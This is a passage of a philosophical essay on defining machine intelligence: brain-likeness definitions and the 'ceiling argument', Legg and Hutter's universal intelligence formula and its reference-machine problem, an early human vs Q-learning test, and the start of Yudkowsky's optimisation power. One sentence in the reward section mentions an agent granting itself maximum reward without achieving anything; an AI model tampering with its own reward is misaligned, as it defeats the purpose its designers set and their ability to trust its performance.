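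A coarser version of the brain definition counts more machines as intelligent, though not always for good reasons. Suppose it requires only a network of many simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, added a small neural network to score positions, which a hand-written formula had done before. Stockfish was already much stronger than any human player. The network made it stronger still, but the program kept searching through millions of positions. Under the coarse definition, Stockfish had no intelligence until it gained at least some that year.

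Language models are a harder case. They are neural networks that learn to predict text, so they pass the coarse test, and they converse in a much more humanlike way than Deep Blue plays chess. But similar output can come from very different processing, as Block showed with his table of conversations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the real example of image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures. Their labels match people's for a huge range of pictures, yet a change that people can't see can make a network label a picture as something else entirely. Some researchers have found that the network is responding consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that it uses an alien process that works, and they compare its mistakes to our optical illusions. Someone who holds the brain definition would have to treat the same finding as evidence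 that the network has little intelligence, even if it labelled pictures more accurately than people do.

The brain definition covers no existing machine if it requires a detailed enough match to the brain, but it covers most of modern AI if a coarse enough match will do. Anyone who chooses a level of detail because it includes the machines that perform well is sorting machines by performance.

### The ceiling argument

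A definition that classifies machines badly can be repaired by moving the boundary. The problem with "more intelligent than a person" is more serious, because it seems to follow from the definition wherever the boundary is. The argument has two premises:

1. A thing is intelligent to the extent that it is similar to a human brain.
2. Nothing is more similar to a human brain than a human brain is.

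The brain definition makes a thing's intelligence equal to its similarity to a human brain. Nothing is more similar to a human brain than the brain itself, so nothing is more intelligent than a human brain. "Hyperintelligence" would then be a contradiction in terms.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can go. Suppose that minds differ in only one respect, such as how many things they can keep in view at once, and that each mind has a place on a line. The mouse is at 0 and the average human is at 10. Let similarity to the average human be

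$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + |x - 10|},$$

so that it is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

| Mind | Place on the line | Similarity to the average human |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0 | 0.09 |
| Below-average person | 8 | 0.33 |
| Average person | 10 | 1.00 |
| Exceptional person | 12 | 0.33 |
| Machine | 15 | 0.17 |
| Improved machine | 20 | 0.09 |

The machine at 15 can do everything a person can do in this respect and 50% more, but it scores 0.17 against the average person's 1. When its engineers improve it to 20, its score drops to 0.09, the same as the mouse's. The exact formula doesn't matter much, because any measure that depends only on distance from the human gives the same score to the mouse and the improved machine, which are equally far from the human in opposite directions.

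The argument is only about the word "intelligent" and doesn't show that a machine at 20 would be weak or harmless. Someone could accept its conclusion and say that the machine is far more capable than any person but no more intelligent, much as Wang suggested calling some imaginable machines "artificial gods". This is consistent, but it means that we could know without examining a single machine that none is more intelligent than we are. People who ask whether machines will become more intelligent than us are usually asking something they can't answer from a definition, so they would need another word for it.

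### Which human brain?

The second premise also leaves open which human brain is the standard, since human brains differ. The table uses the average brain, which has an unwelcome result for people as well as machines. The exceptional person at 12 scores 0.33, the same as the person at 8. A great mathematician whose brain worked in an unusual way would count as less intelligent than almost everyone else.

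Chilson and Schwitzgebel face the same choice when they define familiar intelligence by its similarity to "us". To a typical member of a rich industrial society, a hunter-gatherer's intelligence is less familiar than a neighbour's. To most college students, the intelligence of a person who can instantly name the weekday of any date in several centuries is less familiar than that of the student down the hall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't have to conclude that either person is less intelligent, because they don't treat the familiar as better. They use familiarity to describe how a mind relates to the people judging it, and they define intelligence separately, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. The brain definition measures intelligence itself by likeness, so it would have to rate people less like the chosen standard as less intelligent.

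One could instead measure each thing against whichever human brain it most resembles. Every person would then score 1, because each person's brain perfectly matches itself. That is fairer, but it makes all people equally intelligent by definition. Or one could use the most intelligent person as the standard. The exceptional person at 12 would then score 1 and the average person 0.33, which is a more sensible order. But to identify the most intelligent person, one must already be able to compare people's intelligence, and similarity to a human brain can't help with that.

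### Could anything be more like a brain than a brain is?

The most direct way to escape the ceiling is to reject the second premise. There is evidence against a general version of it, even though it sounds like a truism. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky criticises theories that treat similarity as closeness in a space, which assume that nothing can be closer to a thing than the thing itself. Yet in some recognition experiments, people identify an object as something else more often than they identify it correctly. If similarity is measured by how often people mistake one thing for another, then a thing isn't always most similar to itself. Similarly, judges in some versions of the Turing test have taken a machine for a human more often than they took the real human for one.

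These results concern how alike things seem to an observer under particular conditions, and an observer can expect the wrong things or have a poor view. The brain definition depends on how a system works, and one that seems more human than a human in conversation might work nothing like a human.

Tversky's own theory of similarity gives the escape no help. He represents each object as a set of features, $A$ for the object $a$ and $B$ for the object $b$, and calculates the similarity of $a$ to $b$ as

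$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term counts the features the two objects share, the second those only $a$ has, and the third those only $b$ has. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are never negative, so shared features can only raise similarity and unshared ones can only lower it.

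Suppose a human brain has ten equally prominent features and all three weights are 1. An exact copy of the brain shares all ten and scores 10. A damaged brain that has lost two of them scores $8 - 2 = 6$. A machine with all ten features and five useful new ones scores $10 - 5 = 5$, so it ranks below the damaged brain. If we set $\alpha$ to 0, so that extra features don't lower the score, the machine rises to 10 and ties with the copy. No choice of weights can rank the machine above the copy, because it can't share more than all of the brain's features.

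The way people actually judge similarity seems to count further against the machine. Tversky found that subjects rated a less prominent country as more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. He explained this by supposing that when people judge how similar $a$ is to $b$, they give more weight to features that only $a$ has than to features that only $b$ has. In the question "How similar is this machine to a human brain?", the machine is $a$, so its five extra features would lower its similarity rating more than five missing ones would.

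In one sense, the formula allows similarity above the human level. Two copies of the fifteen-feature machine score 15 when compared with each other, while two copies of the brain score 10, because the machines have more features in common. But the brain definition is about similarity to the human brain, so the machines' similarity to each other doesn't count.

Even so, people do say that someone is "more Catholic than the Pope", and others understand them. They mean that this person comes closer than the Pope does to an ideal of being Catholic, not that he resembles the Pope more closely than the Pope resembles himself. This suggests a more promising way out.

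### Measuring against an ideal brain

Categories often have better and worse examples. A dog is a better example of a mammal than a dolphin is, partly because it has more in common with most other mammals. In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou showed that some categories work differently. Foods to eat on a diet can be as different as celery and clear soup, and a food is a better example the closer it comes to an ideal, such as having no calories. Barsalou found that a food's resemblance to the others in the category did not predict how good an example people thought it was. Later work found that ideals also play some part in ordinary categories. People seem to judge how good an example a vegetable is both by its resemblance to other vegetables and by how close it comes to the ideal of being as nutritious as possible.

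The ideal for a category can be an extreme that few or none of its members reach. Most diet foods contain some calories, and a new product with none would be a better diet food than any of those. Similarly, someone could define intelligence as similarity to an ideal human brain, which no actual person has. Exceptional people could then score higher than average ones, and a machine could score higher than anyone.

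If the ideal in the numerical example is moved from 10 to 20, the average person at 10 scores only $1/(1+10) = 0.09$ and the exceptional person at 12 scores 0.11. The machine at 15 scores 0.17, more than either person, and the improved machine at 20 scores 1. Hyperintelligence is now possible, but there is still a ceiling at 20. A machine at 25 would score only 0.17, because exceeding the ideal lowers the score as much as falling short of it.

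It is hard to say why the ideal is at 20. Barsalou's ideals come from people's goals. Zero calories is ideal for diet food because people diet to lose weight, but it would be a bad ideal for food on a polar expedition. An ideal brain also has to be ideal for something. If it is ideal for learning quickly, solving problems or getting what its owner wants, then those results determine the standard. Similarity to the ideal brain is then only an indirect measure of how close a system comes to achieving those results, and it would be simpler to measure the results themselves.

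A neurologist might picture an ideal brain the way an anatomy textbook shows an ideal heart, free of disease and damage. This ideal doesn't depend on what anyone wants to achieve with the brain, beyond its normal working. But a healthy brain is close to a normal one. An unusually gifted brain departs from the ideal, and a machine that goes further departs from it more, so the ceiling is again about 10. An ideal can raise the ceiling only if we have a standard besides brain-likeness by which some kind of brain is better than the normal kind.

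### Treating likeness as a direction

The brain definition puts a ceiling on intelligence if its standard is a fixed point, but it need not if the standard is a direction in which a system can keep moving. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat intelligence as something like a direction in *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Some people object that intelligence matters less than charisma, since politicians and pop stars often do better than nerds. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that by "intelligence" they mean "the property that separates humans from mice", not whatever separates nerds from jocks. This includes charisma, because it also comes from the brain. They describe artificial intelligence as artificial everything-that-separates-human-brains-from-mouse-brains.

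This can be used as a version of the brain definition and as an answer to the ceiling argument, though they don't present it as either. On the line from the mouse at 0 to the human at 10, a mind's intelligence would be its distance from the mouse in the human direction. Nothing in the human brain determines where the line has to end. The machine at 15 is one and a half times as far from the mouse as we are, and the machine at 20 is twice as far.

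The Celsius scale uses two familiar samples to set its numbers, freezing water at 0 and boiling water at 100, and then continues past them, putting the melting point of iron above 1,500. It doesn't matter that molten iron isn't much like boiling water, because the scale doesn't measure similarity to boiling water. Such a scale repairs the definition of "hot" as "like boiling water". The hope is that mice and people can serve as the familiar samples for a similar scale of intelligence, which would also continue past them.

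But the two samples didn't determine what Celsius was measuring. Water at 0 and water at 100 differ in many ways, including how much steam they give off. People could extend the scale beyond 100 only because they had something else to measure, first the expansion of mercury in a tube and later the energy of moving molecules. Human brains also differ from mouse brains in many ways. They are much larger, but an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. They also give a smaller share of their volume to smell, and continuing in that direction would lead to a creature with no sense of smell at all. Neither a larger brain nor a smaller share for smell is what anyone means by more intelligence.

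Tversky distinguishes differences in loudness from differences in pitch. A louder tone can be represented as having all the features of a softer one and some more, while tones of different pitch overlap, each having something that its neighbours lack. If human brains differed from mouse brains as loud tones differ from soft ones, "further in the same direction" would clearly mean having everything we have and more. But a mouse has abilities that we lack, such as mapping its surroundings with its whiskers, so the comparison is at least partly like pitch, and someone has to decide which differences to follow.

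The starting point also matters. In one of Tversky's experiments, people chose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three. When the list was Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. The new country changed which features people noticed. By the same reasoning, people seem to differ from mice in language, planning and technology, but they might seem to differ from a chess engine or a language model in having a body, getting tired and being bad at arithmetic. A direction that began from the language model could easily lead away from anything we would call intelligence.

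Yudkowsky and Soares fairly clearly choose by results. They explain the property by listing things people can do with it, such as walking on the moon, moving a crowd to tears and aiming a rifle. The relevant differences between the brains of mice and people are the ones that make such results possible. (A later section covers optimisation power, a measure Yudkowsky proposed that is openly about results.) So this escape removes the ceiling, but it uses an outcome measure to find the right direction.

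A defender of the brain definition might answer that we need outcomes only at first, to find what to measure. People used to judge temperature by touch, but we can now correct those judgments with a thermometer. In winter, for example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Perhaps our achievements will similarly help neuroscientists find a quantity in the brain that explains them, and that quantity could then be the measure of intelligence, regardless of what someone achieves. This applies the reference argument from the last section to a scale instead of a category.

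I think this would be the best version of the escape if anyone had found the quantity. But if a brain had twice as much of it and still learned no faster, solved no more problems and made no better plans than ours, most people would conclude that neuroscientists had picked the wrong quantity, not that the brain was more intelligent. We trust thermometers over our hands because temperature also explains when things melt, boil and expand. Nothing measured in the brain yet explains enough for us to trust it over our ordinary judgments of intelligence in the same way. A machine with none of this quantity would also score zero, even if it outdid us at everything that made the quantity interesting.

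### Letting likeness decide only who counts

The last way to avoid the problem is to keep likeness to a human brain as the condition for having intelligence, but measure how much there is by something else. In Carnap's terms, the brain definition would supply the classificatory concept, and some other measure would supply the comparative one. Many words work this way. An animal is a horse because of its ancestry and anatomy, but a stopwatch shows which horse is fastest, and the fastest need not be the most typical horse.

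The clearest case is a fast brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the working of one person's brain neuron by neuron but runs a thousand times faster. It could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. On the simple version of the brain definition, it can't be more intelligent than the person. It may even be less intelligent if speed is part of how a brain works, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel list speed among the things that make an intelligence familiar or strange. But if likeness to a brain only determines whether something is intelligent, and not how intelligent it is, the emulation qualifies because it processes information as a brain does, and its speed can make it more intelligent than us. Bostrom calls a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster, a speed superintelligence.

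This escape is consistent, and it gives the answer most people would want about the emulation, but its defenders still have to specify the second measure, which can't be speed alone. Suppose the boundary is loose enough to include other mammals, and someone emulates a mouse's brain and runs it a million times faster than a human brain. Measured by speed, the mouse would be far more intelligent than any person, although it would never learn to read. Speed seems to matter in the human case because a person who could do a year's thinking in a morning would solve more problems and make better plans. Those are outcomes, and without a measure of outcomes there is no good reason to rank by speed instead of by, say, electricity consumption.

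It is also odd to use one test for whether something is intelligent and another for how intelligent it is. With most adjectives, a single scale decides both. A tall building has a good deal of height, and a taller one has more. With separate tests, a language model might do better than any person on the second without being intelligent at all, because its inner workings were too unlike ours. One can avoid the contradiction by ranking only the things that qualify as intelligent, just as a horse race excludes motorcycles. But there has to be a reason for that rule, and anyone who wants to know whether a machine can outthink them will also care about the machines it excludes.

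Chen also wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing when we compare two AI systems as when we compare two people, because otherwise one word would stand for two concepts. The escape can meet this requirement by using the same second measure for both people and AI systems. But all people have human brains, so the test of brain-likeness never makes a difference when we compare two people. When people call one child brighter than another, they must therefore be judging by the second measure.

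## Intelligence as success at goals in many environments

The best-known attempt at such a measure comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) and Marcus Hutter. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives this definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole world.

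Legg and Hutter drew this sentence from ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists. W. F. Dearborn, for instance, called it the capacity to learn or profit by experience, W. V. Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg called it a person's skill in achieving whatever they want in life. Legg and Hutter read all ten as describing someone dealing with something outside themselves, so their sentence includes an agent and an environment. They also read the definitions as concerning success, which requires a goal. They took the emphasis on learning and adapting to imply that people don't know in advance what they will face, so doing well in one familiar situation isn't enough.

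Other definitions list mental abilities. One signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and say that abilities people lack might produce it too. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), an earlier version of their paper, they concede that some researchers will reject their definition, but reply that anyone who wants to make machines more useful will still want what it describes.

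### The formula, term by term

The formula gives an agent $\pi$ a score, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The last term, $V_\mu^\pi$, measures how well the agent does in one environment, $\mu$. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect over the whole interaction. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so $V_\mu^\pi$ also lies between 0 and 1.

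In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so $V = 0.5$. An agent that picks 0, 1 or 2 at random is right a third of the time, so $V \approx 0.33$. If both coins are much more likely to land heads, an agent that notices this and switches to guessing two will do better than one that doesn't.

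The formula adds up these results over a set of environments, $E$, which contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including ones that behave randomly. Legg and Hutter wanted the widest range they could get, but they left out environments that no computer can simulate because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them.

There are infinitely many environments in $E$, so they can't all count equally. Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\mu)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as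 much.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on it. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, which follows from the simplest rule that fits. A more complicated formula, $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ = 1 to 4, but then gives 58.

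The weighting also keeps lucky mistakes from counting for much. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points at twenty ten-dollar notes in turn, asks "Yes or no?" each time, and hands over the note if the player says yes. An intelligent player learns to say yes every time, but when the player says it at the thirteenth note, the man shoots. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. But an environment in which "yes" always pays takes fewer bits to describe than one with a deadly exception at the thirteenth note, so it gets more weight, and the intelligent player does better on average.

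Deep Blue's $V$ is very high for chess, but chess is only one environment in the sum, and a fairly complex one, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic learning program, which records the rewards that followed each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the best record. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

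### Where people fall on the scale

The formula doesn't mention brains. The agent can be any rule for choosing actions, and one of Legg and Hutter's examples is a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. The formula can therefore measure people, but it doesn't use them as the standard. Unlike IQ, which compares a person with other people, an agent's $\Upsilon$ doesn't depend on other agents' scores.

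This definition avoids the ceiling argument because it allows a machine to have a higher $\Upsilon$ than a person, and so to be more intelligent.

There is still a maximum score, but it is set by AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, rather than by humans. AIXI considers every environment in $E$ that fits what it has observed so far, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so nobody can build AIXI. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score.

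No one knows how far people are from this ceiling. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but note that much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) doubts that people are nearly optimal at achieving goals, though he says he can't rule it out. He sees no good argument that we are near even the limit of what is biologically possible, and he expects that much more intelligent machines are possible, since we surpass dogs and dogs surpass worms.

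Hutter compares the ceiling on intelligence to perfect play in a game. Children can learn a perfect strategy for noughts and crosses, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it takes far too much calculation for anyone to follow, so players can keep improving without reaching it. He adds that a tiny difference in score near the ceiling might decide which of two agents survives, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

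### The choice of reference machine

To define $K$, one must first choose a reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer that determines which programs describe which environments. This is like choosing a programming language, since the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The choice can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A does very well in the first and badly in the others, while agent B is mediocre in the first and does very well in the others.

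| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | $K$ on machine 1 | $K$ on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and B is more intelligent:

$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525$$
$$\Upsilon(B) = 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875$$

On machine 2, the second and third environments each take one more bit to describe, so their weights fall to 1/8 and 1/16. Now A is more intelligent:

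$$\Upsilon(A) = 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875$$
$$\Upsilon(B) = 0.25 + 0.1125 + 0.05625 = 0.41875$$

Neither agent has changed, and each earns exactly the same rewards as before.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. A theorem limits it, because any reference machine can run a translator that simulates another, so $K$ can differ between two machines by at most the length of a translator. That difference matters little when measuring the complexity of a huge file, but the weights depend exponentially on $K$. Even a 100-bit translator, which is very short for a program, could change a weight by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

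Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. For an agent that only has to predict a sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but an agent that acts can make a mistake it never recovers from. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 forever after one first action and a reward of 0 forever after the other. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Every agent that starts with the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. If AIXI, set up for a different reference machine, happens to start with the unrewarded action, it is one of the least intelligent agents on this scale.

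They also describe reference machines that favour a fixed routine, which can be anything a computer can follow. The heavily weighted environment behaves normally while an agent follows the routine, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI set up for such a machine will stick to a bad routine as long as it expects some reward from it, so it never learns that the alternatives are harmless. As a result, it can score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

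Leike and Hutter prove that when $E$ includes all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent that did would rank higher on any reference machine. But for any agent, there is an environment that rewards it for what it does and punishes a rival for doing something else. So if two agents perform differently in any environment, a suitable choice of weights can put either one first.

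Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily each machine can simulate the others, but his method turned out to have no solution. Another proposal accepts only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike objects that someone must still choose the standard machine. The proposal also might not exclude the bad machines, since one that makes AIXI stick to a routine until AIXI expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

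The formula therefore still depends on a human choice, though a less direct one than choosing the human brain as the standard. People have to decide which language makes simple things short, and they will probably prefer one that fits what already seems simple to them. They will also reject a machine on which doing nothing ranks first, because they already think doing nothing isn't intelligent. Carnap would not have minded this, since he wanted a new concept to agree with most uses of the old one. But it means we can't use the formula to correct our judgments about intelligence as freely as its exactness suggests.

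The choice of reference machine could even bring back the ceiling at the human level. If a computer could in principle reproduce a person's behaviour, then by Leike and Hutter's result some reference machine gives that person very close to the maximum score. Nobody has any reason to choose that machine except to get this result. Still, the formula can't establish that anything can be much more intelligent than we are without a reasonable choice of reference machine.

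### Turning the formula into a test

Even with the reference machine settled, nobody can calculate an agent's score. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones will. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can only check for some patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all.

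This is a fair defence of the definition, but anyone who wants to compare people and machines needs an approximation. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents in a large sample of environments produced by randomly generated programs. They also suggest replacing $K$ with computable measures that also count a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a more detailed test of this kind in *Measuring universal intelligence*. A year later, a group that included both of them tried a simplified version on people.

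In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the test to 20 students and staff from a university department. They gave the same exercises to Q-learning, a standard program that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Each environment was a small network of cells, shown to people as coloured squares. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see both characters but did not know which was which, and had to work out where to go.

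Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells. Players had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, for a total of 350 across all seven. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random could expect to average 0. The researchers used abstract symbols for the characters because a skull for Evil would have given people an unfair hint.

People scored 0.237 on average and Q-learning scored 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither did better in any size of environment. Both tended to score lower when the characters' patterns were more complex, especially Q-learning (a correlation of −0.44, against −0.26 for people).

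Some details favoured the program. The researchers had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on randomly generated environments of the same general kind, and they could reset it between exercises, whereas people carried over whatever they had picked up from the last one. The sample was also small. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't think these details explained the result. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough to show the difference between it and a person.

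The experiment is now only of historical interest as evidence about people and machines, since Q-learning was already about two decades old and today's systems can do far more. It is more useful as evidence about the test, because the researchers trusted a test based on a precise theory less than their prior judgment that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. This seems right, but it shows again how much the theory depends on judgments people made without it.

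Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attributed much of the problem to how the theory weights environments. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so simple environments dominate. In the three-environment example, the first accounts for more than half of the total weight on either machine. An environment that takes 30 more bits to describe than another counts about a billionth as much. They also argued that the weighting rules out rich interaction even in complex environments, since an environment with a long description need not contain anyone to talk to or any knowledge to build on.

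The usual reply is that preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, so a test should reward it. But Occam's razor is a rule about which environment an agent should expect before it has much evidence, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment matters more. The world in which people do science, raise children and run companies is presumably very complex, so success in it would add almost nothing to $\Upsilon$. An agent that was hopeless at all of these things could outscore one that was excellent at them if it did slightly better in a few very simple environments.

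A test can also reward simple explanations without relying on simple environments. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which predates the formula, asks people to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), as well as much harder ones. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that test takers only predict and never act.

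Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed giving more weight to environments that involve other agents or let an agent build on what it has already learned. This could produce a better test, but they warned that it might end up measuring what someone knows instead of how well they learn. It also requires people to decide which environments matter. The group continued with a further test, which Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, describe. They still wanted a test with a mathematical basis that would work for people, other animals, machines and even groups. (François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a different objection to measuring intelligence by performance, which a later section covers, as another does objections to any single score.)

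### Reward in place of goals

The one-sentence definition is about achieving goals, but the formula measures reward. Legg and Hutter made this substitution because a test needs a way to convey the goal to the agent, and many agents don't understand language. Nobody can explain to a dog that it should fetch a stick, but it will learn to if it gets a treat each time. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get treats, but the trainer can get it to pursue almost anything by changing what it gets treats for.

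This measure works only if the agent wants the reward. Sternberg's definition, one of the ten that Legg and Hutter began with, is about getting what you want, but their formula measures success by the reward the environment gives. Chen gives the example of a person and an AI system playing a puzzle game. The system plays only for points, while the person may give up some points to have more fun. If so, the person's lower score partly reflects a different goal rather than less ability.

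An extreme case is an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. Leike and Hutter point out that it is just as hard to score very low on their scale as very high, because swapping high rewards for low ones turns one task into the other. The agent with the lowest score is therefore as good at planning and learning as AIXI, but uses these abilities to avoid reward. It succeeds very well at its own goal, yet under the formula it is the least intelligent agent possible.

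Scoring each agent on its own goals, as the measure of optimisation power in the next section does, would avoid this result, but we would then have to find out what those goals are. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which would observe the environment and decide the agent's reward. They didn't want the agent to control its own rewards, because it could then give itself the maximum without achieving anything, which they compare to taking drugs. For simplicity, they made the goal system part of the environment. This is reasonable for machines that engineers build to pursue a given reward, but it makes comparisons with people much harder.

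Two other criticisms of reward are weaker. Chen argues that defining intelligence by reward overrates greedy agents, which take what they can get now instead of waiting for more. This may be true if someone measures reward at each step, but $V$ covers the whole interaction. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or spend a turn climbing for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for the same two turns. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom and gets a lower $V$.

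Chen also thinks that definitions based on adapting to environments are too broad, because they could count bacteria as intelligent, or tardigrades, which are tiny animals that can survive freezing and extreme pressure. This would be a serious problem if success meant only survival, and Legg and Hutter joke that bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on earth. But an agent can't get a high $\Upsilon$ just by surviving. It has to learn what earns a reward in a vast number of environments, most of which have nothing to do with staying alive, and a tardigrade would fail in nearly all of them.

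### Success by any means

Legg and Hutter accept that Block's table of conversations, which he thought had the intelligence of a toaster, could be one of the most intelligent agents there are if someone extended it to enough environments. Many people will find this consequence harder to believe. Leike and Hutter use such a table to prove that a computer can come close to AIXI's score. The table lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise during the first $k$ steps, and after that the agent repeats a single action forever. If $k$ is large enough, the later steps hardly affect the score.

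Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an enormous table, as long as it succeeds. They argue similarly about Searle's room that if understanding affects what an agent can do, $\Upsilon$ will partly measure it, and otherwise it is of no practical concern. This is a good answer for someone who wants to know what a machine will be able to do, but it doesn't refute Block, who was asking whether success is all that people mean by intelligence.

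Dennett's reply to Block suggests limiting the resources an agent may use, which would exclude the table, but Legg and Hutter reject this limit too. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency matters to engineers but is not part of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter do count one kind of efficiency, however. An agent that needs many turns to learn what works will usually collect less reward than one that learns quickly, and they say that finding a solution by trying a vast number of possibilities might not take much intelligence. But an agent that tries all those possibilities internally before acting loses no reward, because the environments in $E$, unlike most real ones, wait as long as necessary for each action.

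## Intelligence as optimisation power per unit of resources

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by how well an agent satisfies its own preferences, relative to the resources it uses to think. Legg and Hutter's measure uses rewards from the environment instead and does not account for those resources. Yudkowsky set out the main idea in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

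Yudkowsky wanted a definition that didn't use people as the standard. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another post from 2008, he imagines the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test, which compares its wingspan and manoeuvrability with the average pigeon's. He thought IQ would be just as bad a standard for machines.

### Counting the better outcomes

Yudkowsky's example of an optimised object is a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways of arranging its atoms would make a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of its air conditioner would almost always produce a car without working air conditioning. The Corolla's designers therefore achieved one of a very small fraction of the possible outcomes, and optimisation power measures how small that fraction is.

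To calculate it, first rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one. Divide the total by this count and take the logarithm to base 2:

$$\text{OP} = \log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of outcomes and $n$ is the number at least as good as the one achieved. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size, so an agent with 20 bits of optimisation power can hit a target of about one in a million outcomes. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because many targets are far smaller than that. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

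Suppose there are 1,024 ways to lay out a warehouse, and a person and a machine each look for the one that gets orders out fastest. The person finds the 16th best layout and the machine finds the 4th best.

| Layout | Layouts at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
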